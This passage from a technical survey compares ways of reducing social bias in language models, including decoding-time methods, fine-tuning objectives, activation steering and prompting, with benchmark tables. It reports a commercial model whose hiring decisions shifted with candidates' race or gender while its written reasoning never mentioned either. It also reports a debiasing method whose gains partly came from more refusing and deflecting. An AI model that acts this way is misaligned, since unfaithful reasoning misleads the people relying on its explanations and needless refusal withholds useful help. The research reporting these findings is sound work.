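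Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest of the five. Schick and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and it differs from the 2026 training procedure of the same name. It first puts a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" in front of the prompt to see which words become more likely. It then scales down the probabilities of those words when the model writes its real answer. It acts at *decoding*, the step that turns probabilities into words, and changes neither the vectors nor the loss, so it belongs to neither family.

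Self-Debias reduced bias consistently across the four models and three attributes, improving every CrowS-Pairs score and 11 of the 12 StereoSet scores. The improvements were often small, and for gender in BERT, INLP did better on both benchmarks. Self-Debias also cannot help a classifier built on the model's vectors, because it leaves those vectors unchanged.

The survey also fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on the GLUE language-understanding tasks. BERT averaged 77.7 without debiasing and between 76.3 and 77.8 with it, while GPT-2 averaged 73.0 without it and between 72.6 and 74.2 with it. The damage to language modelling had mostly disappeared. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, caution that such averages hide some of the loss in performance, because many test items contain no words that debiasing affects. On items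 with female, male or stereotypical words, they found that the usual figures underestimated the effect of debiasing on every task.

Meade and colleagues think fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever debiasing removed that the task needs. If so, it might relearn the bias too.

### Debiasing on one task, then fine-tuning on another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, produced the main evidence that debiasing can survive further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a first task with a debiasing objective, replaced the classification layer, and fine-tuned the whole model on a second task without debiasing. Their six datasets covered hate speech, toxic tweets, the biographies, and *coreference resolution* (working out which words refer to the same person).

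For the biographies they used adversarial training. For hate speech they used *explanation regularisation*, which penalises a model for relying on particular words:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w,x)^2.$$

Here $w$ runs over the words in text $x$ that appear on a list of 25 group names, and $\phi(w,x)$ is the change in the model's prediction from deleting $w$. If a model gives "I am a Muslim" a hate score of 0.7, and deleting "Muslim" lowers the score to 0.2, then $\phi$ is 0.5 and the penalty is $0.25\alpha$. The method needs a word list but no information about the writers.

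The hate speech rows below give the absolute difference between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, summed over groups, on 77,000 template sentences. The next row gives the average TPR gap in percentage points, and the last gives the difference in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Lower is better in every row.

| First task → second task | Second task only | First task without debiasing | First task with debiasing | Debiasing on the second task itself |
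|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront posts → Gab posts | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab posts → Stormfront posts | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Biographies → other biographies | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Biographies → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not reported |

In the first four rows, debiasing on the first task left the final model less biased than ordinary fine-tuning did. But much of the benefit came from training on the first task, even without debiasing. From Stormfront to Gab, that training alone accounts for 6.0 of the 7.8 points gained, and the remaining 1.8 points are smaller than the variation between runs. The effect of debiasing itself clearly carried over only when both tasks used posts from Gab. For coreference, training on biographies made the model more biased, and debiasing on the biographies undid about half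 of the increase.

Debiasing on the second task worked better wherever the table allows a comparison, except on the toxic tweets. Models fine-tuned directly on those tweets classified 78.8% of the harmless tweets in African American English as harmless. The figure was 81.2% after adversarial training on another set of tweets and 77.5% after adversarial training on the toxic tweets themselves. When Jin and colleagues instead split one set of tweets in half and debiased on the first half, the figure for the second half got worse.

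Freezing the debiased encoder did not always preserve its benefits. From Stormfront to Gab, it lowered the false-alarm measure from 12.2 to 7.8 but reduced F1 by 4.5 points. From Gab to Stormfront, it raised the measure from 6.9 to 8.2 and reduced F1 by 9 points. On the tweets, it cut the share of harmless African American English tweets recognised as harmless from 81.2% to 64.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a frozen encoder leaves the new layer too little to work with, so the layer relies on simple misleading cues.

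Jin and colleagues also studied why debiasing sometimes lasts. At the end of the first stage, the task loss and the debiasing penalty pull the encoder's weights in opposite directions with equal force. If both pulls are weak, relying more on group names would barely reduce the task loss, and training on a similar second task starts from that point. If both are strong, only the penalty keeps the model from relying more on group names, and the model can rely on them again once the penalty is removed. They measured the pull towards group names and found that it stayed weak throughout the second stage in debiased models.

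### Debiasing before any task

Developers of general language models usually hope for something more ambitious, since they have no first task to debias on. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call the underlying assumption the *bias transfer hypothesis*: stereotypes learned in pre-training turn into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If this were the main source of harm, removing the stereotypes before fine-tuning should help.

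*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* found that debiasing a pre-trained model before fine-tuning did little to reduce classifiers' unequal treatment of groups on two tasks. A regression analysis linked this unequal treatment more closely to bias in the fine-tuning data than to bias in the pre-trained model. Pre-training still mattered, because simple changes to how often words appeared together in the fine-tuning data had no effect on a pre-trained model. Developers therefore cannot assume that light editing of the task data will be enough.

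Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, reached a similar conclusion with seven encoders and three methods: CDA, dropout, and a method they call all-layer token-level debiasing, which other papers call Context-debias. This last method retrains the encoder with the loss

$$L=\alpha\sum_{t,a}(v_a\cdot h_t)^2+\beta\sum_{w}\lVert h_w-h_w^{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

The training objective has two terms. The first pushes the vector $h_t$ of a word such as "nurse" towards a right angle with $v_a$, the average vector of a gendered word such as "she". The second keeps every word's vector close to its original value. Because both terms act on word vectors, the objective targets representations.

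All three methods lowered bias on three intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning, bias was generally lower in a sentence-similarity task, which tests whether a model rates "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". But it tended to be higher than without debiasing in the biographies and in natural language inference. With Context-debias, one version of BERT showed less bias on every intrinsic measure but more on all three tasks.

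Kaneko and colleagues offer two reasons why the similarity task was different. Its training data has the most balanced mix of feminine and masculine words (1,304 and 2,126), and it is far smaller, with 5,700 examples compared with 251,000 for biographies and 393,000 for inference. Size seems to be the stronger reason, because the biographies have almost the same ratio of feminine to masculine words (20,720 to 35,412), yet more of the encoders became more biased on them.

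Kaneko and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Jin and colleagues, whose evaluation they describe as covering one model and two datasets about gender. Jin and colleagues did use one model, but they used six datasets, four of them about hate speech and dialect. The two sets of results are also easier to reconcile than a rebuttal suggests. Jin and colleagues debiased a model while it learned a labelled task, and got their clearest result when the second task was nearly identical to the first. Kaneko and colleagues debiased a general model on news commentary, using word lists or heavier dropout, before it had learned any task.

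### How fine-tuning can bring bias back

Kaneko and colleagues name two ways in which task data can restore bias in a debiased model. A text may itself express a prejudice, such as "All Muslims are terrorists", or a neutral text may have a biased label. For example, a model learns that nurses are women from an example that labels "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking". In the first case, they say, the model learns to predict the words of the prejudiced text. But their experiments fine-tuned models only to predict task labels, so biased labels better explain what they observed.

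The new classification layer is where this starts, because it has to learn everything from the task data. Take equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, with women making up 90.8% of the nurses and 14.8% of the surgeons, as in Bias in Bios. Suppose one coordinate $g$ of the vector is 1 for women and −1 for men, and let $u$ be the weight that connects it to the score for "nurse". At first the layer gives each occupation a probability $p$ of 0.5. With $y=1$ for nurses and $y=0$ for surgeons, the gradient of the loss for $u$ is the average of $(p-y)g$:

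$$\tfrac12\left[(-0.5)(0.816)+(0.5)(-0.704)\right]=-0.38.$$

The average value of $g$ is 0.816 among nurses and −0.704 among surgeons. A negative gradient means that training increases $u$, so the layer starts to associate women with nursing at the first step. If each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, both averages and the gradient would be zero.

Now suppose debiasing has shrunk the coordinate to 0.1 and −0.1. The gradient and the coordinate that $u$ multiplies are both a tenth as large, so under plain gradient descent gender's effect on the score grows at first about a hundredth as fast. A long fine-tuning run on hundreds of thousands of examples can make up for this delay. If debiasing has removed the coordinate completely, the new layer has no gender coordinate to use. But ordinary fine-tuning also updates the encoder, which still receives the word "she" as input, and encoding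 gender again lowers the loss on the same labels. The guarantees for linear erasure covered fixed vectors, and fine-tuning changes the vectors.

Kaneko and colleagues measured bias in two encoders every 500 steps during 5,500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias rose on every task, in both the original and debiased versions. The rise alone proves little, because a new classifier that cannot yet recognise any occupation has no TPR gap, and the gap can grow as it learns. Comparing debiased models with the originals at the same step is more informative. On most tasks, some debiased models were more biased than the originals even early in training, although they had scored better on every intrinsic measure.

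### Gender information that the usual measures miss

Some debiased models may never have lost the information. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested Context-debias, SentenceDebias and CDA on large versions of BERT and ALBERT. They measured bias with SEAT and the log probability bias score (LPBS), which compares how likely a model is to fill the blank in "_ is a doctor" with "she" or "he", after adjusting for how common each word is.

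They also trained a probe to distinguish the vectors of female words such as "mother" from those of male words such as "king", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences with no gendered words. They counted how often the probe's prediction matched the stereotype. The last two columns of the table come from fine-tuning BERT on biographies from 14 occupations. "Effect of swapping" is the average change in the predicted probability when the gendered words in a biography are swapped.

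| BERT version | SEAT | LPBS | Probe accuracy | TPR gap | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 |

Context-debias looks excellent on SEAT but harmful on LPBS, while SentenceDebias looks useless on SEAT but good on LPBS. A developer could therefore pick the measure that favours the chosen method without realising it. Context-debias did hide the most gender information from the probe, whose 62% accuracy may be close to guessing. The list of stereotyped words has 21 female and 30 male entries, so a probe that always answered "male" would be right for 59% of them.

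SentenceDebias shows how a method can hide bias without removing it. Debiasing barely changed the probe's accuracy, but it reduced the average distance of the probe's probabilities from 0.5 from 0.20 to 0.02. Accuracy can stay the same because a probability of 0.52 gives the same answer as 0.70. A new classification layer can amplify the small remaining difference by learning larger weights.

None of the three methods changed the TPR gap by more than 0.005, which is within the margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03. Yet SentenceDebias cut the effect of swapping gendered words by almost 90%. Its projection removes much of what "he" and "she" contribute to the sentence vector, so swapping those words makes little difference. But real men's and women's biographies also differ in many other ways that the classifier can still use, so the TPR gap can persist.

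Changing the task data worked somewhat better, though the differences are also within the margins of error. When Tokpo and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the biographies to the fine-tuning data, the original BERT's gap fell to 0.122, and combining this with CDA in pre-training gave 0.116. The evidence is clearer in their second task, detecting toxic comments, where gender-swapping the task data reduced the gap in false positives between comments about men and about women from 0.118 to 0.065. Debiasing the language model alone left that gap between 0.108 and 0.128.

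Tokpo and colleagues also object to how Steed and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning. The usual form of LPBS measures the wrong vectors when a model has been debiased with SentenceDebias, so it can show an improvement that doesn't extend to the stereotyped words. This weakens any claim about how much bias the models had before fine-tuning, but it doesn't affect the finding that the classifiers were still discriminatory afterwards. Tokpo and colleagues' own experiments support that finding.

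### Debiasing the last layer or the encoder

Debiasing during fine-tuning avoids relearning, but the result may depend on a layer that the next user replaces. When Orgad and colleagues retrained the last layer of a biography classifier on the original data, most of the bias that downsampling had removed returned (see the previous section).

Their coreference experiments had better results. They applied CDA to the task's training texts and also tried anonymisation, which removes names. The table gives the difference in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

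| Training data | Compression of gender | Gap before retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Counterfactual copies added | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

With both changes to the data, about three quarters of the improvement survived retraining, whereas less than a fifth survived for the downsampled biographies. This difference is consistent with the results for compression, which measures how easily a probe can extract gender. Counterfactual copies made gender harder to extract from the coreference model, so the encoder itself had changed. Downsampling the biographies hardly affected compression.

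This matters for Jin and colleagues' proposal to debias a model once and let others reuse it. Orgad and colleagues warn that such a model may bring unexpected bias into its next task. Their test was milder than that kind of reuse because they froze the encoder while retraining. If a user fine-tunes the whole model on skewed data, bias can return in both the encoder and the layers on top of it.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

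Many users of newer language models put instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. This is called *in-context learning*. It changes no weights and adds no classification layer, so biased labels cannot permanently alter the model.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning*, compared debiasing by fine-tuning with debiasing by prompt on eight small models with 61 to 256 million parameters. They fine-tuned with CDA and Context-debias. In the prompts, they either asked the model to avoid stereotypes or showed it examples of counterfactual statements. To make the comparison fair, they chose fine-tuned versions whose bias scores nearly matched those from prompting.

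At equal levels of debiasing, prompts reduced performance less in question answering, inference and coreference. They also changed the models less. The researchers measured this change by the cosine similarity between each model's final vectors for the same input before and after debiasing, where 1 means no change in direction.

| Debiasing method | Question answering | Inference | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
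| CDA, fine-tuning all weights | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Context-debias, fine-tuning all weights | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Prompt with an instruction | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Prompt with examples | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Bias in the model also predicted bias in the task better with prompts than with fine-tuning. Across nine pairs of measures, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 with fine-tuning and from 0.29 to 0.44 with prompts. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. With eight models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, although the correlation was higher with prompts for all nine pairs.

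*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* extends the study of bias transfer to larger text generators, including Mistral, and contrasts its findings with earlier fine-tuning studies, in which the pre-trained model's fairness had little effect on the adapted model's. If bias carries over more strongly with prompting than with fine-tuning, debiasing a model before release should help prompted systems more than the experiments with BERT and RoBERTa imply.

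## The two families in chat models

A chat model replies in sentences instead of producing occupation scores that a developer could correct, so researchers judge its bias by its answers, such as whether it recommends equally qualified men and women for interview at the same rate. Objective debiasing now mostly means fine-tuning the model on better and worse answers, with losses such as DPO. Representation debiasing means changing the model's *activations*, the vectors that each layer produces for each token, while the model runs. A simpler alternative to both, available to anyone, is to ask the model to be fair.

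### Three ways to edit an activation

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) distinguishes three edits. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation $h$ encodes gender, averaging 5 in texts about women and 3 in texts about men, and let $u=(1,0)$ be the gender direction.

| Edit | Formula | A woman's vector (5, 2) | A man's vector (3, 2) |
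|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, with $v=(-2,0)$ | $h+v$ | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Ablation | $h-(h\cdot u)\,u$ | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Affine editing, with $b=4$ | $h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u$ | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |

*Steering* adds the same vector to every activation. The two groups' activations stay as far apart as before, so a probe could still tell them apart. Steering edits the representation to change the model's behaviour, not to remove information about the group.

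*Ablation* and *affine editing* both remove the difference along $u$. Ablation sets the coordinate to 0, a value the later layers may never have received in training. Affine editing sets it to 4, the midpoint between the groups, which is less likely to disrupt the model.

### FairSteer

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, steer a model only when its activations suggest a biased answer. The method has three steps:

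1. Train a linear classifier to detect bias from the activation $a$ of the last token in the prompt. Its training examples count as biased if the model chose the stereotyped answer and unbiased if it chose a neutral one. The classifier gives a probability $\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$ that the activation is unbiased.
2. Compute a steering vector from 110 pairs of prompts. In one pair, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. One prompt ends with the answer "not enough information" and its twin ends by blaming the 58-year-old. The vector is the average difference between the two activations:

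$$v=\frac{1}{110}\sum_{i=1}^{110}\left(a_i^{\text{unbiased}}-a_i^{\text{biased}}\right).$$

3. When the model runs, add $v$ to the activation if the classifier's probability is below 0.5. Otherwise leave it alone.

All of this happens in one layer, between the 13th and the 15th depending on the model. The model's weights never change.

The method works well on BBQ. The table gives results for prompts without worked examples. The bias score is multiplied by 100 and covers only questions whose context doesn't determine the answer.

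| Version | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, bias | Llama 2 13B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.0% | 13.62 | 48.6% | 5.86 |
| Vector always added | 62.2% | 0.71 | 52.8% | 0.05 |
| Vector added when the classifier detects bias | 90.2% | 1.46 | 74.0% | −0.82 |

The vector alone removes nearly all the measured bias, but it makes Llama 3 less accurate. Half of BBQ's questions contain enough information to answer them, and a vector computed from "not enough information" answers probably pushes the model towards that answer even when it is wrong. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from the classifier, and the evidence for the classifier is weak. Li and colleagues trained it on four fifths of a dataset that included 58,492 BBQ examples, as many as the whole benchmark contains, so its training data probably included most of the test questions.

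Results on other benchmarks are better evidence of how far the method generalises. On UnQover, a set of questions that lack the information needed to answer them, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%, but a rival prompt-based method reached 99.8%. On CrowS-Pairs, none of the six models improved by as much as 1.5 points. When GPT-4 rated the stereotyping in longer texts from 0 to 100, Vicuna 13B improved from 20.3 to 14.2 and Llama 3 only from 19.4 to 19.2. Side effects on exam questions were small, with accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test falling by at most 0.4 points.

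### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested affine editing on a more realistic task. They gave models real CVs from the IT sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

With a short, simple prompt, the instructions made interview rates almost equal across groups. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the commercial models.

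Three leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, then returned when the prompt also asked them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

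The researchers' remedy starts from a separate set of invented scenarios, labelled by race and gender. For each attribute and each layer:

1. Average the activations for each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Divide each coordinate of $r_+-r_-$ by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $u$.
3. Compute the midpoint $b=\tfrac12(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u)$.
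4. While the model reads a CV, replace every activation $h$ by $h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u$.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, a preference that deleting names from CVs would not have prevented.

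Because of step 2, the edit doesn't meet the condition for perfect linear erasure described earlier. Dividing by the standard deviations generally turns $u$ away from the difference between the group averages, so part of that difference remains after the edit, and a linear probe might still detect race or gender in the activations. But the decisions became almost equal, which is another sign that fair predictions don't require complete removal.

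The test also avoids the conflict between demographic parity and accuracy, because every CV appears in each version, which makes the groups equally qualified. In a real pool of applicants, treating identical CVs equally would not guarantee equal interview rates.

Affine editing lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 3.7 points in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Plain ablation had damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. Affine editing also requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind commercial models don't normally give their customers. Karvonen and Marks compared it only with prompts, so their experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have done as well.

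### Steering against fine-tuning

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) directly compares an activation method with fine-tuning on a different kind of bias. Given a text in African American English (AAE), chat models tend to continue it in Standard American English (SAE), as though the dialect were a mistake. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

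Removing the dialect signal would make this worse, since the model needs to recognise AAE to continue in it. The researchers therefore strengthened the signal by adding the average difference between activations for 7,000 AAE tweets and their SAE translations in four layers. To choose the layers, they added random noise to the dialect words, restored the clean activation in one layer at a time, and looked for the layers where this brought back the most preference for AAE.

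The main measure for an AAE context $x$ is

$$\log P(\text{AAE continuation}\mid x)-\log P(\text{SAE continuation}\mid x),$$

which is positive when the model prefers to stay in the writer's dialect. Across the six models, which had 14 to 70 billion parameters, steering improved dialect matching about twice as much as the strongest alternative. The alternatives were prompting, a decoding method that gives the context more weight, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Steering also largely preserved the models' fluency in SAE.

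This is good evidence for steering on this task, but another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the SAE versions, while the AAE versions came from real tweets. Some of the apparent preference for SAE may therefore be a preference for tidy, machine-written text, and the "dialect direction" may partly capture the difference between tidy text and tweets.

### Training and prompting on BiasFreeBench

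*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares four training methods and four prompting methods on seven chat models. It includes no activation methods, so it compares objective debiasing with prompting but not with representation debiasing.

Three of the training methods used StereoSet. Supervised fine-tuning trained each model to continue a sentence with an anti-stereotyped one. For example, a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work was followed by "She is a young woman with perfect vision." DPO trained the model to prefer that answer to a stereotyped one about an older white man. The task vector came from a biased copy of the model. The fourth method, safe reinforcement learning, used separate data to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. It then trained the chat model on both scores.

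The prompting methods were:

- *self-awareness*, which warns the model about a type of bias
- *self-reflection*, which asks it to check its first answer and respond again
- *self-help*, which asks it to rewrite the question to remove bias before answering
- step-by-step prompting, which asks it to reason in a way that avoids bias

The *Bias-Free Score* is the percentage of answers that do not follow a stereotype. On BBQ, where Xu and colleagues used only questions without enough context, it is

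$$100\times\frac{N_{\text{anti-stereotyped}}+N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{stereotyped}}+N_{\text{anti-stereotyped}}+N_{\text{unknown}}}.$$

The other test, FairMT-Bench, consists of five-turn conversations with open-ended answers. Its score is the percentage of final answers that a majority of three automatic judges label as unbiased. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Type | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
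|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 52.41 | 76.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training | 52.11 | 82.10 |
| DPO | Training | 58.56 | 82.54 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Training | 46.09 | 88.74 |
| Task vector | Training | 82.77 | 80.61 |
| Self-awareness | Prompting | 52.55 | 89.20 |
| Self-reflection | Prompting | 82.66 | 82.96 |
| Self-help | Prompting | 95.52 | 78.83 |
| Step-by-step prompting | Prompting | 82.82 | 94.40 |

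On BBQ, three of the four prompts beat every training method except the task vector, which seriously damaged other abilities. Llama's accuracy on COPA, a two-choice test of causal reasoning, fell from 94% to 60%, not far above guessing, and its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 22.6 points. The other training methods hardly affected these abilities. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model copy used for subtraction was trained on stereotyped or anti-stereotyped answers.

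Training looks better on FairMT-Bench than on BBQ. All four methods improved Llama's score on FairMT-Bench, where the prompting methods averaged 86.4 and the training methods 83.5, compared with 78.4 and 59.9 on BBQ. Other models gave different results. On BBQ, DeepSeek's 7B chat model scored highest with the task vector (93.9), while DPO lowered Qwen 2.5's score from 44.3 to 43.4.

The training data may have put training at a disadvantage to prompting. Training on StereoSet taught the models to continue stories with an anti-stereotype, but the right answer to every BBQ question in this test is that there isn't enough information to tell. The prompts, by contrast, warned the models about bias when they had to answer. A fairer test would also train on examples in which the model declines to guess, like many of those Allam used for DPO.

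The BBQ prompts named only the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers and asked the model to choose one, so a model choosing at random would score 50. Llama's score of 52.41 before debiasing could therefore mean that it does not lean towards stereotypes. It could also mean that Llama leans strongly towards them when it names someone, if the rest of its answers are "unknown". The score also cannot detect overcorrection, because a model that always chose the anti-stereotyped answer would score a perfect 100.

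Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 in five sizes. Prompting worked better as the models grew, while training results stayed about the same. If that pattern holds for today's much larger models, prompting should have a bigger advantage over training, though these experiments cannot confirm it.

### FairSteer, DPO and nine other methods

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested both families on the same models and benchmarks. They compared their method with eleven others, including FairSteer and DPO, on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B.

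Their method, DIY, adapts five exercises that psychologists have used to reduce prejudice in people. One is to imagine a person who contradicts the stereotype, and another is to take the viewpoint of the person being judged. The model can either learn the exercises through fine-tuning on 500 examples or be prompted to use them to revise its first answer. The table shows the Llama 3.1 8B results most relevant to the two families. The revision prompts for these results contain no worked example. "WinoBias gap" is the difference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in a coreference task.

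| Method | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | BBQ bias, too little context (ideal 0) | BBQ bias, enough context (ideal 0) | WinoBias gap (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 65.2 | 58.3 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.277 |
| FairSteer | 65.1 | 60.2 | 22.8 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| DPO | 63.2 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 35.5 | 0.278 |
| BiasEdit | 52.1 | 57.0 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 0.277 |
| DIY, training only | 64.2 | 56.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.261 |
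| DIY, revision only | 45.8 | 45.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.120 |
| DIY, training and revision | 49.1 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

Neither FairSteer nor DPO reduced bias consistently. FairSteer increased bias in all three models on BBQ questions with too little context, where Li and colleagues had reported a large reduction. DPO nearly eliminated bias on those questions but made it far worse on questions where the context gives the answer. Its StereoSet score of 15.5 means that the model preferred the anti-stereotype in about 85% of cases.

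These rows are weaker evidence about the two families than they appear. Raj and colleagues took their DPO recipe from an information-retrieval paper about "source bias", which is a different problem from social bias. The original FairSteer paper labels its prompt pairs inconsistently, and one reading of its formula gives a vector that points towards biased answers. Building the vector that way would give roughly the result in the table, but there is no evidence that this happened.

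The baselines may also have run under slightly different conditions from the untreated model. On Llama 3.3 70B, the untreated model scored 60.0 on StereoSet, while six of the eleven baselines scored between 62.0 and 63.0. Six methods as different as a prompt, a steering vector and DPO are unlikely to all worsen the score by almost the same small amount.

Raj and colleagues' own method took the top two places in the average ranking on every model. That is a reason for caution, since researchers usually understand their own method better than the ones they reimplement. But comparisons within the method are less affected by this problem, and they agree with BiasFreeBench. Fine-tuning on its own changed little, and asking the model to revise its answer produced most of the improvement. Revision also takes twice as long because the model answers every question twice.

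Some of the improvement may come from models refusing or deflecting more often and giving less specific content. In a small test with 50 open-ended prompts, combining training with revision reduced the average harm rating from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 6. The rating for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, and the rating for respectful, specific content fell from 1.66 to 0.14. Revision without training led to much less refusing or deflecting (0.34), but reduced the harm rating only to 0.76.

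### How far prompting can be trusted

Prompting does well in both of these comparisons, but *Bias after Prompting* reached a less favourable conclusion with four models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families. The task was coreference: each sentence contained two occupations and a pronoun, and the model chose which occupation the pronoun referred to. An occupation's bias is how often the model chooses it when the pronoun is male, minus how often it does when the pronoun is female. The researchers averaged the absolute values over 40 occupations. They also measured how closely the occupations' biases under a prompt correlated with their biases in the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

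| Prompt for Llama 3 8B | Average bias | Correlation with the model's original bias |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Answer, then revise to remove bias | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Answer first with neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Assert the opposite stereotypes for most people | 9.3% | −0.47 |

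The average bias is more useful than the correlation, because a prompt that halved the bias of every occupation would leave the correlation unchanged. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a prompt has failed. But the averages also show that the usual instructions and self-revision had little effect on bias or increased it.

Both prompts that worked have drawbacks. Asserting the opposite stereotypes, for example that most drummers are women, requires the user to know the model's stereotypes in advance, and the negative correlation shows that this prompt tended to reverse them. Replacing gendered words with neutral placeholders before asking the real question worked well on Llama 3 8B, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.3%. On Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, the correlation with the original bias stayed above 0.9 with this prompt.

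Self-revision helped in *Debias It Yourself* and BiasFreeBench but failed here, where the prompt wording and the tasks were different. A model can get a perfect score on BiasFreeBench's version of BBQ by refusing to choose between two people, but half of the pronoun sentences have a definite answer the model must find.

*Bias after Prompting* also compared two models before and after *instruction tuning*, the general training that teaches a text predictor to follow requests. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 or more. Instruction tuning left most of the models' gender bias in place, so a user's prompt had to counteract it every time.

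## Design choices that change the result

FairSteer reduced bias on BBQ in its inventors' tests but increased it in tests by Raj and colleagues, although both teams used 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Such disagreements are common, partly because each method leaves important choices to the people applying it. They must decide how many directions INLP removes and from which layer, or which words CDA swaps and whether to use it from the start of pretraining. Changing one of these settings can change which method performs better.

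### When to intervene

Developers can apply CDA or heavier dropout from the start of pre-training or during extra training of a finished model, which takes far less compute. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compares the two options by measuring how easily a probe can extract gender from each layer of an encoder.

Their measure comes from *description-length probing*, the source of the "compression" figures in earlier sections. Voita and Titov (2020) introduced it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* because a probe's accuracy can mislead. In one test, a probe identified each word's part of speech from the lowest layer of the encoder ELMo with 93.7% accuracy. When they instead gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, accuracy rose to 96.3%. Random labels follow no pattern,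 so the probe must have memorised them.

Description-length probing counts the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. Suppose Alice knows the vectors and genders of $n$ people and Bob knows only the vectors. Alice sends Bob the genders in batches, using as few bits as she can:

1. For the first $t_1$ people, she spends one bit each, since neither of them has a probe yet.
2. Both train the same probe on the genders sent so far.
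3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next batch. If it gives a person's true gender a probability of $p$, that person costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the genders.

If $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ people, the total cost and the compression are

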